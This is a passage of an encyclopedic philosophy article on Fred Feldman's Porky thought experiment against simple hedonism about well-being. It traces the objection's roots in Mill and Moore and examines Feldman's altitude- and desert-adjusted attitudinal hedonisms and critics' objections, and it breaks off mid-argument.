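# Fred Feldman's Dirty Old Man objection to simple hedonism

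## The case of Porky and the argument built on it

The Dirty Old Man objection is an argument against hedonism about well-being, the view that a life is good for the person who lives it just to the extent that it is pleasant. The objection rests on an imagined man whose long life is full of intense, base sensual pleasure and contains nothing else of note. The simplest form of hedonism implies that his life is excellent, which most people deny.

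In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman described a man named Porky who spends all his time in a pigsty, where he has sex with the pigs and takes great pleasure in it. He lives happily this way for many years, with no human friends, no interesting knowledge and no other source of pleasure. The pigs never injure him or give him diseases, and he is neither lonely nor bored. "Dirty old man" is only a label for the example.

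### Well-being and simple hedonism

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Feldman distinguishes this from whether the life is morally good and whether it benefits others. Someone who wears herself out nursing the sick and dies young and miserable may have led an admirable and useful life that was bad for her. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, a dissertation Feldman supervised, Sarch (2009) also distinguishes welfare from aesthetic value and from excellence. Philosophers test theories of welfare against intuitions about particular lives, and Sarch points out that the test works only if those intuitions are about welfare. A reader who finds Porky disgusting, or who worries about the pigs, has not yet judged whether his life is good for him.

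The judgement also concerns Porky's life as a whole, so one could grant that he is having a good time on any given afternoon and still deny that a life of such afternoons is good.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Money, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, lacks intrinsic value because it is worth nothing to anyone who cannot spend it. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good for people and only pain is intrinsically bad for them. On this view, friendship, knowledge and health make a life better only through the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent.

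Simple hedonism adds a rule of measurement. The size of a pleasure or a pain depends on its intensity and its duration and on nothing else, and the well-being of a life is the sum of its pleasures minus the sum of its pains:

well-being = Σ (intensity × duration) of pleasures − Σ (intensity × duration) of pains

The rule goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian. Bentham listed other features of pleasure, such as how certain it is and how likely it is to lead to more, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only intensity and duration have intrinsic value for the individual. Bentham held that the source of a pleasure makes no difference, so pleasure from push-pin, a parlour game, is as valuable as pleasure from music and poetry. Nelson (2020) examines an especially austere version, on which all pleasures also feel fundamentally alike.

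To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary woman averages four units of pleasure and three of pain a day and lives for eighty years. Her net gain is one unit a day for 29,200 days, or 29,200 units. Suppose Porky has five units of pleasure a day and no pain, and lives in the sty for forty years. His total is 73,000 units. On simple hedonism, his life is two and a half times as good as hers, even though it is half as long.

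### What the stipulations rule out

Each detail of the story rules out a reply the hedonist might make. Porky's pleasure is intense ("great pleasure") and long-lasting ("many years"), and since he has no injuries or diseases, there is no pain to subtract from it.

Porky's lack of boredom and loneliness is the most important of these details because it rules out an answer that hedonists have long relied on. John Stuart Mill argued that human beings have faculties more elevated than animal appetites and that, once aware of these faculties, they do not count anything as happiness unless it satisfies those faculties. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, puts this in hedonist terms by arguing that a person with endless good food and good sex and nothing else would probably grow bored and depressed, and that the displeasure would eventually outweigh the pleasure. This is plausible for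 most people, but Feldman stipulates that it is false of Porky, so a hedonist cannot reply that his life is actually unpleasant.

Porky's lack of friends, knowledge and other pleasures also ensures that whatever value his life has must come from the pleasure he gets in the sty. Critics of hedonism often hold that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty are good for people in their own right. If Porky had a happy marriage and visited the sty at weekends, the marriage might make his life good, and readers could not tell from the example what the weekends were worth.

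Porky's activities are also real, and he knows what they are. He differs in this from the people in the best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that feeds its users pleasant but unreal experiences. A philosopher who thought hedonism went wrong only by ignoring the difference between real and illusory experience would have no objection to Porky's life.

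The example leaves open what is wrong with Porky's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* sorts objections into those on which something besides pleasure matters and those on which some pleasure has no value or is bad. Porky's case could support either kind. Perhaps his pleasures are as good for him as anyone's, and his life is poor because it lacks love and understanding. Or perhaps the pleasures themselves are defective. Both explanations contradict simple hedonism, but someone who accepts the first will want to add other goods to the theory, while someone who accepts the second will want to change the value it gives to pleasures.

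### The argument

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, quotes Feldman's description and turns it into an argument of three lines. In substance it runs:

1. If hedonism is true, someone who lives as Porky does could have a high level of well-being by the standard of normal human lives.
2. Nobody who lives as Porky does could have a high level of well-being by that standard.
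3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Porky doesn't need to exist, because if hedonism is a theory of what makes any life good, a single possible life that it ranks wrongly refutes it. Replying that real people would tire of the sty therefore doesn't help. Bramble states the premises for the life of a pig as well as for a human life like Porky's. The human version is simpler because it avoids comparing the pleasures of different species.

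The first premise follows from simple hedonism by arithmetic, but it is less secure for hedonism in general. Bramble defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have had lives that went equally well for them. This definition leaves open how the pleasures in a life combine, so it does not by itself imply that Porky does well. If the argument is sound, it refutes simple hedonism, but it applies to other versions only to the extent that they also rank his life highly.

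The second premise rests on a disputable judgement about the case. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, suggests that people rate such lives poorly because they lack dignity, virtue or achievement, not because they lack welfare. Even people who share the judgement may mean claims of very different strength by "not high in well-being".

**The life is not good for him at all.** On this reading, Porky's pleasures add nothing to his well-being, however intense they are. To reach this verdict, a theory has to give base pleasures a value of zero or less. The view has precedents. Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought some pleasures disgraceful or base, and Franz Brentano held that pleasure in what is bad has negative value. But the view is harder to accept when one compares Porky with a man who spends the same years in a dreamless coma. If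 Porky has no other goods, he is no better off than that man if his pleasures have zero value, and worse off if their value is negative. Many people who would hate to be Porky will hesitate to go that far.

**The life is worse for him than an ordinary life.** This claim is much easier to accept, because it allows that Porky gets something, perhaps a good deal, out of his years in the sty. Simply being unwilling to change places with him could support this claim, but nothing stronger. Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers unending sexual pleasure to anyone who will give up books for ever, and says he would refuse. He would almost certainly also refuse unlimited books if he had to give up all bodily pleasure. So the first refusal may show only that a life with one kind of pleasure is missing something. It does not show that bodily pleasure is worthless, or even inferior.

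A theory can yield this verdict by giving base pleasures less weight. In the invented example, if each unit of Porky's pleasure counts as a fifth of a unit, his forty years are worth 14,600, half the value of the ordinary life. A theory could also rank the two lives in this order by counting his pleasures in full but giving enough weight to friendship and knowledge.

**The life is worse for him however long it lasts.** Bramble thinks the intuition survives any extension of Porky's life. Discounting Porky's pleasures at a fixed rate cannot account for this unless the discount reduces their value to zero, because any fixed daily gain eventually adds up to more than any finite sum. At a fifth of their face value, his pleasures still bring him one unit a day, so he draws level with the ordinary woman after eighty years and overtakes her if he lives longer. At a hundredth, he catches up after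 1,600 years. Crediting her with a fixed amount for her friendships does not help either, since Porky eventually passes that total as well.

Porky's pleasures could still have value, because their total can stay below a ceiling if later pleasures add less and less. For example, if each year in the sty were worth half as much as the year before, no number of years could be worth more than twice the first. On the figures above, that limit is 3,650 units, far short of 29,200. But such a theory gives up the plain addition of simple hedonism, on which the ten-thousandth afternoon counts as much as the first if it is equally pleasant.

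### Earlier versions in Mill and Moore

The complaint behind the example goes back to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates asks what a life of pleasure would be worth without memory or thought, and compares it to the life of an oyster. Hedonists can reply that pleasure is a conscious experience, so an oyster's life doesn't test their theory. They cannot say this about Porky, because he is conscious of everything he enjoys.

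Mill reports the best-known form of the complaint in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He writes that many people, including some of the most estimable, have a settled dislike of the doctrine that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. They call it mean and grovelling, "a doctrine worthy only of swine", and Mill adds that critics compared the followers of Epicurus to swine very early on. The comparison was unfair to Epicurus, who advised his followers to want little beyond the bare necessities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the phrase to Thomas Carlyle, though Mill does not name a source for it there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the abuse with Bentham's indifference to where pleasures come from.

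Hauskeller takes the charge to be that hedonists make human beings no better than animals, fit to pursue only the same ignoble ends. To answer it, Mill had to show that the specifically human pleasures are better and more worth pursuing, not just that pigs cannot enjoy them, so he introduced his distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Porky is a human being who goes without the human pleasures and never misses them, so the fact that most people need them does not help explain what is wrong with his life.

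G. E. Moore brought sex into the argument over hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903), writing against Henry Sidgwick, the leading hedonist of the previous generation. Moore observed that people commonly regard the lowest forms of sexual enjoyment as positively bad, although these may be the most pleasant states anyone ever experiences. Hedonists therefore cannot simply assume that base pleasures are always weak. Moore then imagined a heaven without beauty or affection, whose inhabitants get the greatest possible pleasure from "perpetual indulgence in bestiality". He thought it would go against common sense to treat the prospect of such a heaven as a good enough reason to pursue refined pleasures now, but he took Sidgwick to be committed to doing so.

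Porky's sty resembles Moore's heaven. Moore asks whether such enjoyment is good or bad, and one may think it bad for the world to contain such enjoyment without thinking it bad for the person who has it. Feldman, however, asks what kind of life is good in itself for the person who lives it. Moore's verdict does not automatically answer that question, since a hedonist about well-being could agree with him about the heaven and still say that its inhabitants are well off.

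Feldman defends hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life*, and he presents the case of Porky as one of a series of classic objections that he means to answer, drawn from writers as different as Plato and Nozick. He starts from a simple theory of sensory pleasure and then, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, builds a family of hedonisms designed to be immune to such objections. He makes these theories possible by shifting from pleasant bodily feelings to attitudinal pleasure, which is the state of being pleased about something.

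## How Feldman revises hedonism to answer the case

By itself, the shift to attitudinal pleasure leaves Porky as well off as before, but it lets Feldman make the value of a pleasure depend on what the person is pleased about. Porky's life is then less good, and how much less depends on the weight given to pleasures like his.

### Sensory and attitudinal pleasure

The warmth of a bath and the tingle of a massage are sensory pleasures, which people feel in their bodies. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased about, enjoying, or being glad of some state of affairs. A woman who is pleased that her daughter has passed an exam has an attitudinal pleasure whose object is her daughter's passing. Shur, in *What is Good for Spock?*, reports that Feldman likens attitudinal pleasure to hope, fear, belief and doubt. Attitudinal pain is being displeased about something.

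People can be pleased about the past, present or future. They have to believe that what they are pleased about is true, but they can be wrong. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* gives the example of Al Gore, who for a time was delighted that he had won an election, although he had not.

Feldman defines sensory pleasure in terms of attitudinal pleasure. A feeling is a sensory pleasure if the person who has it takes intrinsic attitudinal pleasure in the fact that he is feeling it, meaning that he is pleased about that fact for its own sake. If a runner is glad of an ache in his legs only because it shows that his training is working, the ache is not a sensory pleasure.

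On this definition, no sensation is a pleasure in itself. A burning feeling that is a pain to most people can be a pleasure to a masochist, who likes having it. The definition also explains what the pleasures of wine and massage have in common, although they feel nothing alike. The attitude need not feel like anything. In his *Reply to Elinor Mason and Alastair Norcross* (2007), Feldman maintains that someone can take attitudinal pleasure in things without having any pleasurable feelings.

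Porky has both kinds of pleasure. He has certain bodily sensations and is pleased to be having them. Feldman also describes him as enjoying the activities themselves, so his pleasures have at least two objects: that he is feeling these sensations, and that he is doing these things with the pigs.

### Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism

Feldman's basic theory, Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism (IAH), has three clauses:

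1. Whenever someone takes intrinsic attitudinal pleasure in something, that episode is intrinsically good. Whenever someone takes intrinsic attitudinal pain in something, that episode is intrinsically bad.
2. An episode of pleasure is as good as the amount of pleasure in it, and an episode of pain is as bad as the amount of pain in it.
3. The value of a life depends only on the values of these episodes, so the better of two lives is always the one with the greater net amount of intrinsic attitudinal pleasure.

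IAH still counts bodily pleasures, because anyone who has one is also pleased to be feeling it. It also counts pleasures that a purely sensory theory misses. Heathwood imagines a person who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations, and gets it. A purely sensory theory would rate her life poorly, but on IAH it may be full of pleasure.

None of this lowers the value of Porky's life. He enjoys his sensations intensely for many years and nothing pains him, so his net amount of attitudinal pleasure is very large. A man who felt the same sensations while despising himself would score lower on IAH, since self-disgust is an attitudinal pain even without bodily pain. But Feldman stipulates that Porky carries on happily, so the argument's first premise is as true of IAH as of simple hedonism.

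Replacing pleasure with desire would not help either. Heathwood argues that being intrinsically pleased about something is just wanting it for its own sake and believing that one has it. If he is right, IAH is the same theory as the view that people do well when they think they are getting what they want. Porky wants to be in the sty and knows that he is there, so he does well on that view too.

### Weighting a pleasure by its object

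The change does give Feldman an object for every pleasure. A tingle is not about anything, but a person who is pleased is always pleased that something is so. A hedonist can therefore give each object a weight and multiply by it:

value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × weight of its object

IAH is the special case in which every object has a weight of 1. Feldman's truth-adjusted variant gives more weight to pleasure in states of affairs that obtain, which helps with cases like Nozick's machine. Porky's pleasures are in real things, so Feldman needs a different adjustment.

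The weight depends on exactly what the person enjoys. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, imagines a diner eating what seems to be a cheesecake but is made of chicken. The diner is deceived about what he enjoys if he enjoys eating cheesecake, but not if he enjoys having that taste in his mouth. Porky similarly takes pleasure both in the sensations he feels and in what he is doing with the pigs. A happily married man might also be pleased to feel those sensations, so there may be nothing especially base about them as an object of pleasure. Only the activity involves the pigs. A theory that discounted only Porky's pleasure in the activity would leave his pleasure in the sensations at full value, and his total might still be well above zero.

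On one reading of Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures, a pleasure's rank depends on its cause, with poetry causing higher pleasures and pies causing lower ones. Feldman rejects this ranking because it conflicts with the widely accepted principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features, which are those it has apart from its relations to other things. A feeling's cause is not one of its intrinsic features. If a poem and a pie produced exactly the same feeling, equally strong and equally long, the principle implies that the two feelings would have the same intrinsic value.

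On another reading, higher and lower pleasures differ in how they feel. This is consistent with the principle, since how a feeling feels is intrinsic to it. But it makes the activity irrelevant again. If a drug gave Porky the feeling of contemplation while he continued his activities in the sty, his pleasures would become higher ones.

Feldman asks for "a certain amount of conceptual leeway" to treat the object of a pleasure as an intrinsic element of the whole episode. Enjoying a poem and enjoying a pie then differ in themselves, however similar they feel, much as believing that it is raining differs from believing that it is Tuesday. A theory can therefore give the two pleasures different values without violating the principle.

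Berkovski doubts that this is a credible account of pleasure. He grants that one can define a compound of a state of mind and its object, but he sees no reason to identify pleasure with the compound rather than with the state of mind. One could equally define a compound of a desk and the phone on it and call the whole thing a "desk". He also resists the comparison with thought. What a thought represents may help to make it the thought it is, but he denies that pleasures are supposed to represent anything.

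His discussion also suggests another way for Feldman to respect the principle. A life spent writing books differs intrinsically from a life spent in a machine that simulates writing them, just as a life in a pigsty differs intrinsically from a life in a library. The value of a life could therefore depend on what the person does, even if his activities are no part of his pleasures. But a pleasure could then add more or less to a life than its own intrinsic value, which the third clause of IAH does not allow.

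### Altitude: the reconstruction of Mill

Altitude-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism (AAIAH) weights each pleasure by the "altitude" of its object. Pleasures in moral, intellectual and aesthetic matters are high, and pleasures in eating, drinking and sex are low. Feldman offers a theory relevantly like Mill's, so he does not need to show that Mill had the idea of attitudinal pleasure, and there seems to be no evidence that Mill did. Mill judged which of two pleasures was better by asking which one people prefer when they have experienced both. On AAIAH, altitude belongs to the object, so these people's preferences are at most evidence of it.

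All of Porky's pleasures are low, so his life scores poorly on AAIAH. But they count as low because they are bodily, and so are many pleasures that nobody finds objectionable. If bathing is as low as bestiality, a man who spends forty years in a hot bath, enjoying it just as much, gets the same score as Porky. Some readers will accept that, while others will think that the fact that Porky's pleasures come from sex with pigs should affect the score.

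### Desert: worthy and unworthy objects

In Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism (DAIAH), they do make a difference. The weight is the pleasure-worthiness of the object, or how far it deserves to have someone take pleasure in it. Feldman's examples of worthy objects are things that are good or beautiful, and his examples of unworthy ones are things that are evil or ugly. He applies the same idea to pain, which gives four rules:

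| | Object is good or beautiful | Object is evil or ugly |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure** | Counts for more (delight at a friend's recovery) | Counts for less (delight at a friend's ruin) |
| **Pain** | Is worse (misery at a friend's recovery) | Is less bad (misery at a friend's ruin) |

Feldman's rules for pain are harder to accept than his rules for pleasure. They imply that a mother's grief over her murdered child is less bad for her than equally intense misery over a neighbour's good luck. Because Porky has no pain, a hedonist could drop these rules, count every pain in full, and still evaluate Porky's life the same way.

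Altitude and pleasure-worthiness often go together, but not always. A scholar who enjoys the ingenuity of his plan to destroy an innocent colleague has a high pleasure, because the plan is intellectual, but an undeserved one, because it is wicked. The pleasure of a warm bath is low, but there is nothing wrong with enjoying it. Porky's pleasure in his activities ranks low on both scales.

Comparing Porky with the man in the bath can help readers identify the reason for their own judgement. If the two lives seem equally poor, the pigs don't explain the judgement, and the reason must be altitude or the goods that both lives lack. If Porky's life seems much worse, DAIAH explains why, provided that the reader is still judging what is good for Porky and not what is decent.

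### How low the weight must be

An example with new invented numbers illustrates how large an adjustment the weights must make. Porky has 10 units of pleasure a day and no pain for 40 years, for a total of 146,000 units. An ordinary woman has 7 units of pleasure and 3 of pain a day, a net gain of 4, for 80 years, for a total of 116,800. On IAH, Porky's life is better than hers.

Suppose that her pleasures have a weight of 1. Any weight below 0.8 for Porky's pleasures then makes his life worse than hers, so a mild discount is enough for the modest verdict that he does less well than most people. A weight of 0.1 reduces his total to 14,600, an eighth of hers. But any fixed positive weight only delays him, and at 0.1 he would overtake her after 320 years. If her pleasures had a weight of 1.5, because friends and music are worthy objects, he would need 480 years.

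A heavy discount causes a further problem for AAIAH, because ordinary people get much of their pleasure from their bodies. Suppose that 5 of the woman's 7 daily units of pleasure come from food, sex and warmth, and the other 2 from books and conversation. If the bodily pleasures have a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1, her daily pleasure is worth only 2.5 units. If her pains count in full, she has a net loss of half a unit a day, and her life is worth −14,600. AAIAH would then imply that her life was bad for her and Porky's was good for him.

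A defender of AAIAH can avoid this result by giving higher pleasures a weight well above 1. At a weight of 3, for example, the woman in the example nets 3.5 units a day and 102,200 in all. DAIAH can avoid it more simply, since a good dinner is not an unworthy object of pleasure, and so the pleasure taken in it need not lose any value.

If DAIAH adjusts the value of pleasures only by weighting them, the strongest verdicts on Porky require giving his pleasures a weight of zero or less. But Feldman's statement of DAIAH points to positive weights. He writes that an unworthy object "mitigates" the value of a pleasure, which suggests a smaller benefit rather than a harm. The first clause of IAH also makes every intrinsic attitudinal pleasure good, so a version of DAIAH that keeps this clause can make the weight of Porky's pleasures as close to zero as one likes, but the weight must stay positive.

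Derek Parfit, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, goes further and suggests that pleasure in many kinds of object has no value. If Porky's pleasures are of this kind, his total stays at zero however long he lives. Heathwood notes that a theory could also give base objects a negative weight, so that enjoying them makes a life worse.

Berkovski finds a rule of this sort in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The rule multiplies the intensity of a pleasure by more than 1 if the activity is good, by 0 to 1 if it is neutral, and by a negative number if it is bad. Berkovski's examples of bad activities are torture and sexual perversion, which seem to him worse when the person enjoys them intensely. With a weight of −0.1, Porky's forty years come to −14,600. By this rule, he would be better off if he enjoyed the pigs half as much and worse off if he enjoyed them twice as much. These results are more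 plausible as a measure of how bad his behaviour is than of how well his life goes for him.

The other way to keep Porky behind forever is to put a ceiling on the total. This would change the third clause of IAH, because equal amounts of pleasure would no longer always add the same amount to a life. The weights instead change the second clause, which fixes the value of each episode.

### Which version Feldman holds

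Feldman does not necessarily accept a version of hedonism just because he includes it in his book. He could not hold all of these theories at once, because they rank lives differently. One of the book's main themes is the "plasticity" of hedonism. Feldman sets out to show that attitudinal hedonism can take many forms, some of them equivalent to theories that seem opposed to it, including Moore's.

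His attitude to DAIAH is harder to determine. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* credits him with explicitly taking this approach in a 2002 article, and some readers of the 2004 book think he favours DAIAH there as well. In the book he is more sympathetic to it than to most of the other adjustments, but he does not adopt it as his theory of how good lives are. He suspects that people who object to cases like Porky's would hate life in the sty themselves and are projecting their tastes onto Porky, who loves it.

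Feldman does adopt a different theory with a similar name, Subject's Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, which adjusts a pleasure's value according to whether the person deserves it, not whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. He uses it to evaluate whole worlds, not individual lives. If Porky were a wicked man who deserved no pleasure, his enjoyment might do less to make the world better, but his life would be no worse for him.

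Feldman's later work does not settle whether Porky is well off. He defends one form of attitudinal hedonism in *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* (2010) and sketches another in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, but both are theories of what it is to be happy. In the 2010 book he treats whether a happy life is a good one as a substantive question, so calling Porky happy would not yet imply that he is well off.

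Feldman therefore answers the objection in his 2004 book by saying that anyone who cannot accept that Porky's life is good for him can adopt DAIAH and remain a hedonist.

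## Objections to weighting pleasures by their objects

Henry Sidgwick would have said that anyone who adopts DAIAH is no longer a hedonist. He and Moore said the same of Mill, whose distinction between higher and lower pleasures was a model for Feldman's adjustments. Other critics object instead that Feldman never explains what makes an object worthy of pleasure, or that his theory ranks particular lives wrongly.

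### Whether the revised theory is still hedonism

Mill counted the quality of a pleasure as well as its quantity because he did not want to rank a very long animal life, full of simple bodily pleasures, above a human life rich in understanding and friendship. Skelton (2019) explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* that Sidgwick thought this inconsistent. If pleasure is the only good, one pleasure can be better than another only by being more pleasant, and anyone who ranks pleasures by something else relies on a "non-hedonic ground of preference". Skelton points out that, by this standard, a hedonist cannot let even the certainty of a pleasure, which Bentham had listed as a factor, affect its value.

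Moore argued that if two equally strong pleasures can differ in value, then what Mill calls a pleasure must be a compound of pleasure and whatever produces it. The difference in value comes from the thing that produces the pleasure, so something besides pleasure must be good or bad. The same reasoning applies to DAIAH. Suppose a gardener enjoys her roses as intensely as Porky enjoys the pigs, and for as long. DAIAH implies that she is better off, and since the amounts of pleasure are equal, the whole difference comes from the roses and the pigs.

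Berkovski calls this the heterogeneity objection, and he argues that Feldman cannot escape it by making the object part of the pleasure. The theory must still specify how much each kind of object counts, and it cannot base this on the amount of pleasure the object gives, because it already measures that separately. Noble objects must therefore count for more because of their own nature. Berkovski borrows Shelly Kagan's example of the pen used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is valuable because of its connection with the Proclamation, the Proclamation must have value too. Berkovski adds that it does not help to treat a pleasure and its object as a whole worth more than the sum of its parts, because the object's nature still partly determines the whole's value. He concludes that the revised hedonism is indistinguishable from anti-hedonism.

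Sarch quotes an argument from Ben Bradley that supports the same conclusion, although Bradley uses it to defend a principle Feldman accepts, that intrinsic value depends only on intrinsic features. Bradley holds that a theory of well-being should identify the property that is completely responsible for how well a life goes. On DAIAH, that property has to be pleasure in worthy objects rather than pleasure itself, because the same amount of pleasure can be worth more or less depending on its object.

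Feldman replies that every basic bearer of value in his theory is still a pleasure or a pain. Roses, knowledge and friendship add nothing to a life by themselves and only change how much a pleasure counts. He concedes that the standards that set the weights are not hedonic. His reply shows that Berkovski overstates the case, because DAIAH and an ordinary pluralist theory rank some lives differently. A pluralist who adds the value of knowledge to the value of pleasure thinks a learned man's life is better even for learning he never enjoys. DAIAH multiplies instead of adding, so that learning is worth nothing to him.

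Hedonists are not the only ones who weight pleasures by their objects. Robert Adams holds that what is good for a person is mainly the enjoyment of what is excellent. Sarch sets out Adams's view in nearly the same steps as Feldman's, with excellence in place of pleasure-worthiness, and says that "Excellence-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism" would be an appropriate name for it. Adams would presumably dislike the name, but Sarch thinks the dispute would be only about a label.

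Whether DAIAH is a form of hedonism depends on how hedonism is defined. On Bramble's definition, people who felt the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off, so if Porky's pleasures feel just like the gardener's, DAIAH is not a form of hedonism. Berkovski formulates a definition that DAIAH can meet, on which people with the same pleasures are equally well off but pleasures with different objects are different pleasures. Choosing between these definitions does not settle how well off Porky is. A philosopher who accepts DAIAH will assign him the same level of well-being whether they describe the objection as having refuted hedonism or improved it.

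The choice does affect which arguments support the theory. Berkovski opens with a man called Silvio, who develops cancer shortly before dying in a car accident and never has a symptom. The tumours seem to make no difference to how well his life went, and a hedonist can generalise that nothing affects well-being unless it affects how life feels. DAIAH gives the right result about Silvio, since an unnoticed tumour is neither a pleasure nor a pain. But someone who adopts DAIAH cannot accept the generalisation, because on that theory the worth of a pleasure's object can change how well off a person is without changing how the pleasure feels. They therefore lose an important reason for being a hedonist.

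Object-weighting also depends on pleasures having objects. Norcross (2007), in *Varieties of Hedonism in Feldman's Pleasure and the Good Life*, suggests that Feldman's choice between sensory and attitudinal hedonism may be a false dilemma, since a hedonist might appeal to a "feel" that is not purely sensory. If the pleasures of wine and good news share such a feel, a hedonist can explain what unites them without treating pleasure as an attitude, and would need some other reason to weight pleasures by their objects. Feldman defends the attitudinal account in his *Reply to Elinor Mason and Alastair Norcross*. Even if his defence shows that pleasures have objects, object-weighting needs a further argument that those objects matter to well-being.

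### What makes an object worthy of pleasure

Feldman explains pleasure-worthiness mostly by example. Sarch, who considers DAIAH the most plausible theory of its type, tries to supply a general account.

The simplest proposal is that an object deserves pleasure to the extent that it is intrinsically valuable, meaning that it makes the world better. This is circular for utilitarians, who judge how good a world is by how well off its inhabitants are. They would also have to judge how well off people are by how much the things they enjoy improve the world. Suppose Ann and Bea are friends, and each takes pleasure only in the other's doing well. To work out how well off Ann is, a utilitarian would need to know how good it is that Bea is doing well. That depends on how well off Bea is, which depends on how good it is that Ann is doing well. Sarch thinks a milder form of the problem faces anyone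 who counts well-being as even part of what makes a world good.

Listing the worthy objects avoids the circularity. Sarch considers a list by William Frankena that includes life, health, knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Sarch objects that a list does not explain why anything belongs on it. Short lists also exclude too much. If only knowledge, rational activity, love and beauty were worthy objects, the pleasures of drinking beer or driving a fast car would be worth nothing.

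Frankena's much longer list is still little help with Porky. It includes "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds". If this means all kinds, Porky's own sensations are on the list, and he is right to be pleased about them. If it means only certain kinds, we must already know whether his sensations are of those kinds.

Instead of a list, Adams offers the principle that things are excellent to the extent that they resemble God. Because Hitler's great power resembled God's without being excellent, Adams requires the resemblance to be faithful, like that of a good portrait rather than a caricature. Sarch objects that God is also incorporeal and eternal, and it is not obviously better for people to enjoy incorporeal or eternal things. Those who do not believe in God would also have to decide which properties he would have had. They could then say, without referring to God, that it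 is better to enjoy things with those properties.

Sarch's own proposal is that an object is pleasure-worthy to the degree that it would be appropriate to take pleasure in it, and that taking pleasure in it is appropriate to the degree that an ideal observer would approve of someone's doing so. The observer is fully rational, knows all the relevant facts, and is open-minded and free of bigotry. If several such observers disagreed, the answer would be whatever they agreed on after discussion. Sarch supports the proposal by pointing out that such an observer would approve of taking pleasure in the things on Frankena's list.

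It is much less clear that the observer's disapproval gives an independent reason to rate Porky's life lower. She might disapprove of his pleasures because they make for a bad life, but that is the judgement the theory is meant to explain. She might object morally to what he does to the pigs, but that objection would lapse if the pigs came to no harm. Or she might be disgusted. Feldman suspects that ordinary readers react this way, and an open-minded observer should be better than they are at setting disgust aside.

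Sarch suggests working out what the observer would approve of by asking people from many cultures and periods what they approve of, then finding a theory that systematises their answers. Such a survey would almost certainly find disapproval of Porky. But the objection already relies on most people thinking poorly of his life, so a weight derived from similar reactions adds little evidence. The method also needs some way to correct for prejudice. Sarch treats it as plain that the legalisation of interracial marriage does not deserve to cause anyone pain, but many people in the past would have disagreed. If he discounts their answers as bigoted, he needs a standard for deciding which answers are bigoted, and that standard would have to show that disapproval of Porky is not.

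A defender of DAIAH can fairly reply that no theory of value justifies every verdict from scratch. Suppose everyone agrees that delight in cruelty is worth less to the person who feels it. If the best explanation of that judgement also applied to Porky, it would give some support to a low score for him. But cruelty is objectionable largely because someone suffers from it, and Feldman's description does not require Porky to make anyone suffer.

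### Pains and their objects

Sarch objects to Feldman's rules for pain by comparing two lives. In the first, you are in agony because soldiers from an invading army rape and kill your family. In the second, you are in equal agony because your children earn more than you do, someone has cured cancer, and interracial marriage has become legal. DAIAH gives less weight to the pain in the first life because the murders deserve pain and the good news does not. If each life contains 1,000 units of pain, and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the first life scores −500 and the second −1,500, so DAIAH implies that the first life is better for you.

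Feldman's rules are easier to accept as an account of which attitudes are fitting than as an account of what is good or bad for a person. Grief at a murder is the right response, and misery at a cure for cancer reflects badly on whoever feels it. But a fitting attitude can still be terrible for the person who has it. Moore counted hatred of what is good, as in envy, among the great evils, but he was asking what makes the world worse.

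Sarch's remedy is to weight pleasures by their objects and count every pain in full. This gives the right answer about the two lives, but a defender must then explain why the worthiness of the object matters for pleasure and not for pain. If grief is just as bad for a person whatever it is about, one might think that a pleasure is just as good for a person whatever it is about. Some people think that a man who delights in his friend's ruin benefits less than he would from equal delight in the friend's recovery, but don't think that the object of a pain makes a similar difference. A hedonist who already doubts the judgement about Porky will take the failure of the rules for pain as a sign that the rules for pleasure also measure something other than well-being.

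The remedy has an awkward consequence for Porky as well. Feldman stipulates that Porky feels no pain, but suppose he gets 10 units of pleasure a day and 2 of pain from the occasional bite. If his pleasures have a weight of 0.1 and his pains count in full, each day has a net value of -1. His life is then bad for him, although he enjoys himself five times as much as he suffers. Any weight below 0.2 gives this result. Feldman's original rules could make it less severe, since a pig bite is a fitting thing to be pained by, but those same rules gave the wrong result in the case of the murdered family.

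### Lives that differ in more than the objects of pleasure

Michael DePaul's "Glory Days" objection concerns pleasures in respectable objects. Jim Bob hits a home run in extra innings and wins the high school state championship. He fails at almost everything afterwards, but takes great pleasure in that one hit for the rest of his life. Betty Ann wins the state tennis championship and goes on to have a hundred successes in all. She enjoys each as intensely as Jim Bob enjoys his home run, but for a hundredth of the time, so their total pleasure is equal. The objects are equally worthy, so DAIAH ranks the lives equally. DePaul thinks Betty Ann's life is much better.

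Sarch adds a case about achievement. Jack and Jill get the same pleasure from looking at the same works of art, and neither has any other pleasure or any pain. Jill made the works, although she takes no pleasure in having made them. DAIAH again implies that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, but Sarch thinks Jill's life is somewhat better for her.

He responds by widening the idea of worthiness. Instead of asking whether an object deserves pleasure, he asks how appropriate it is for this person to take this much pleasure in it for this long:

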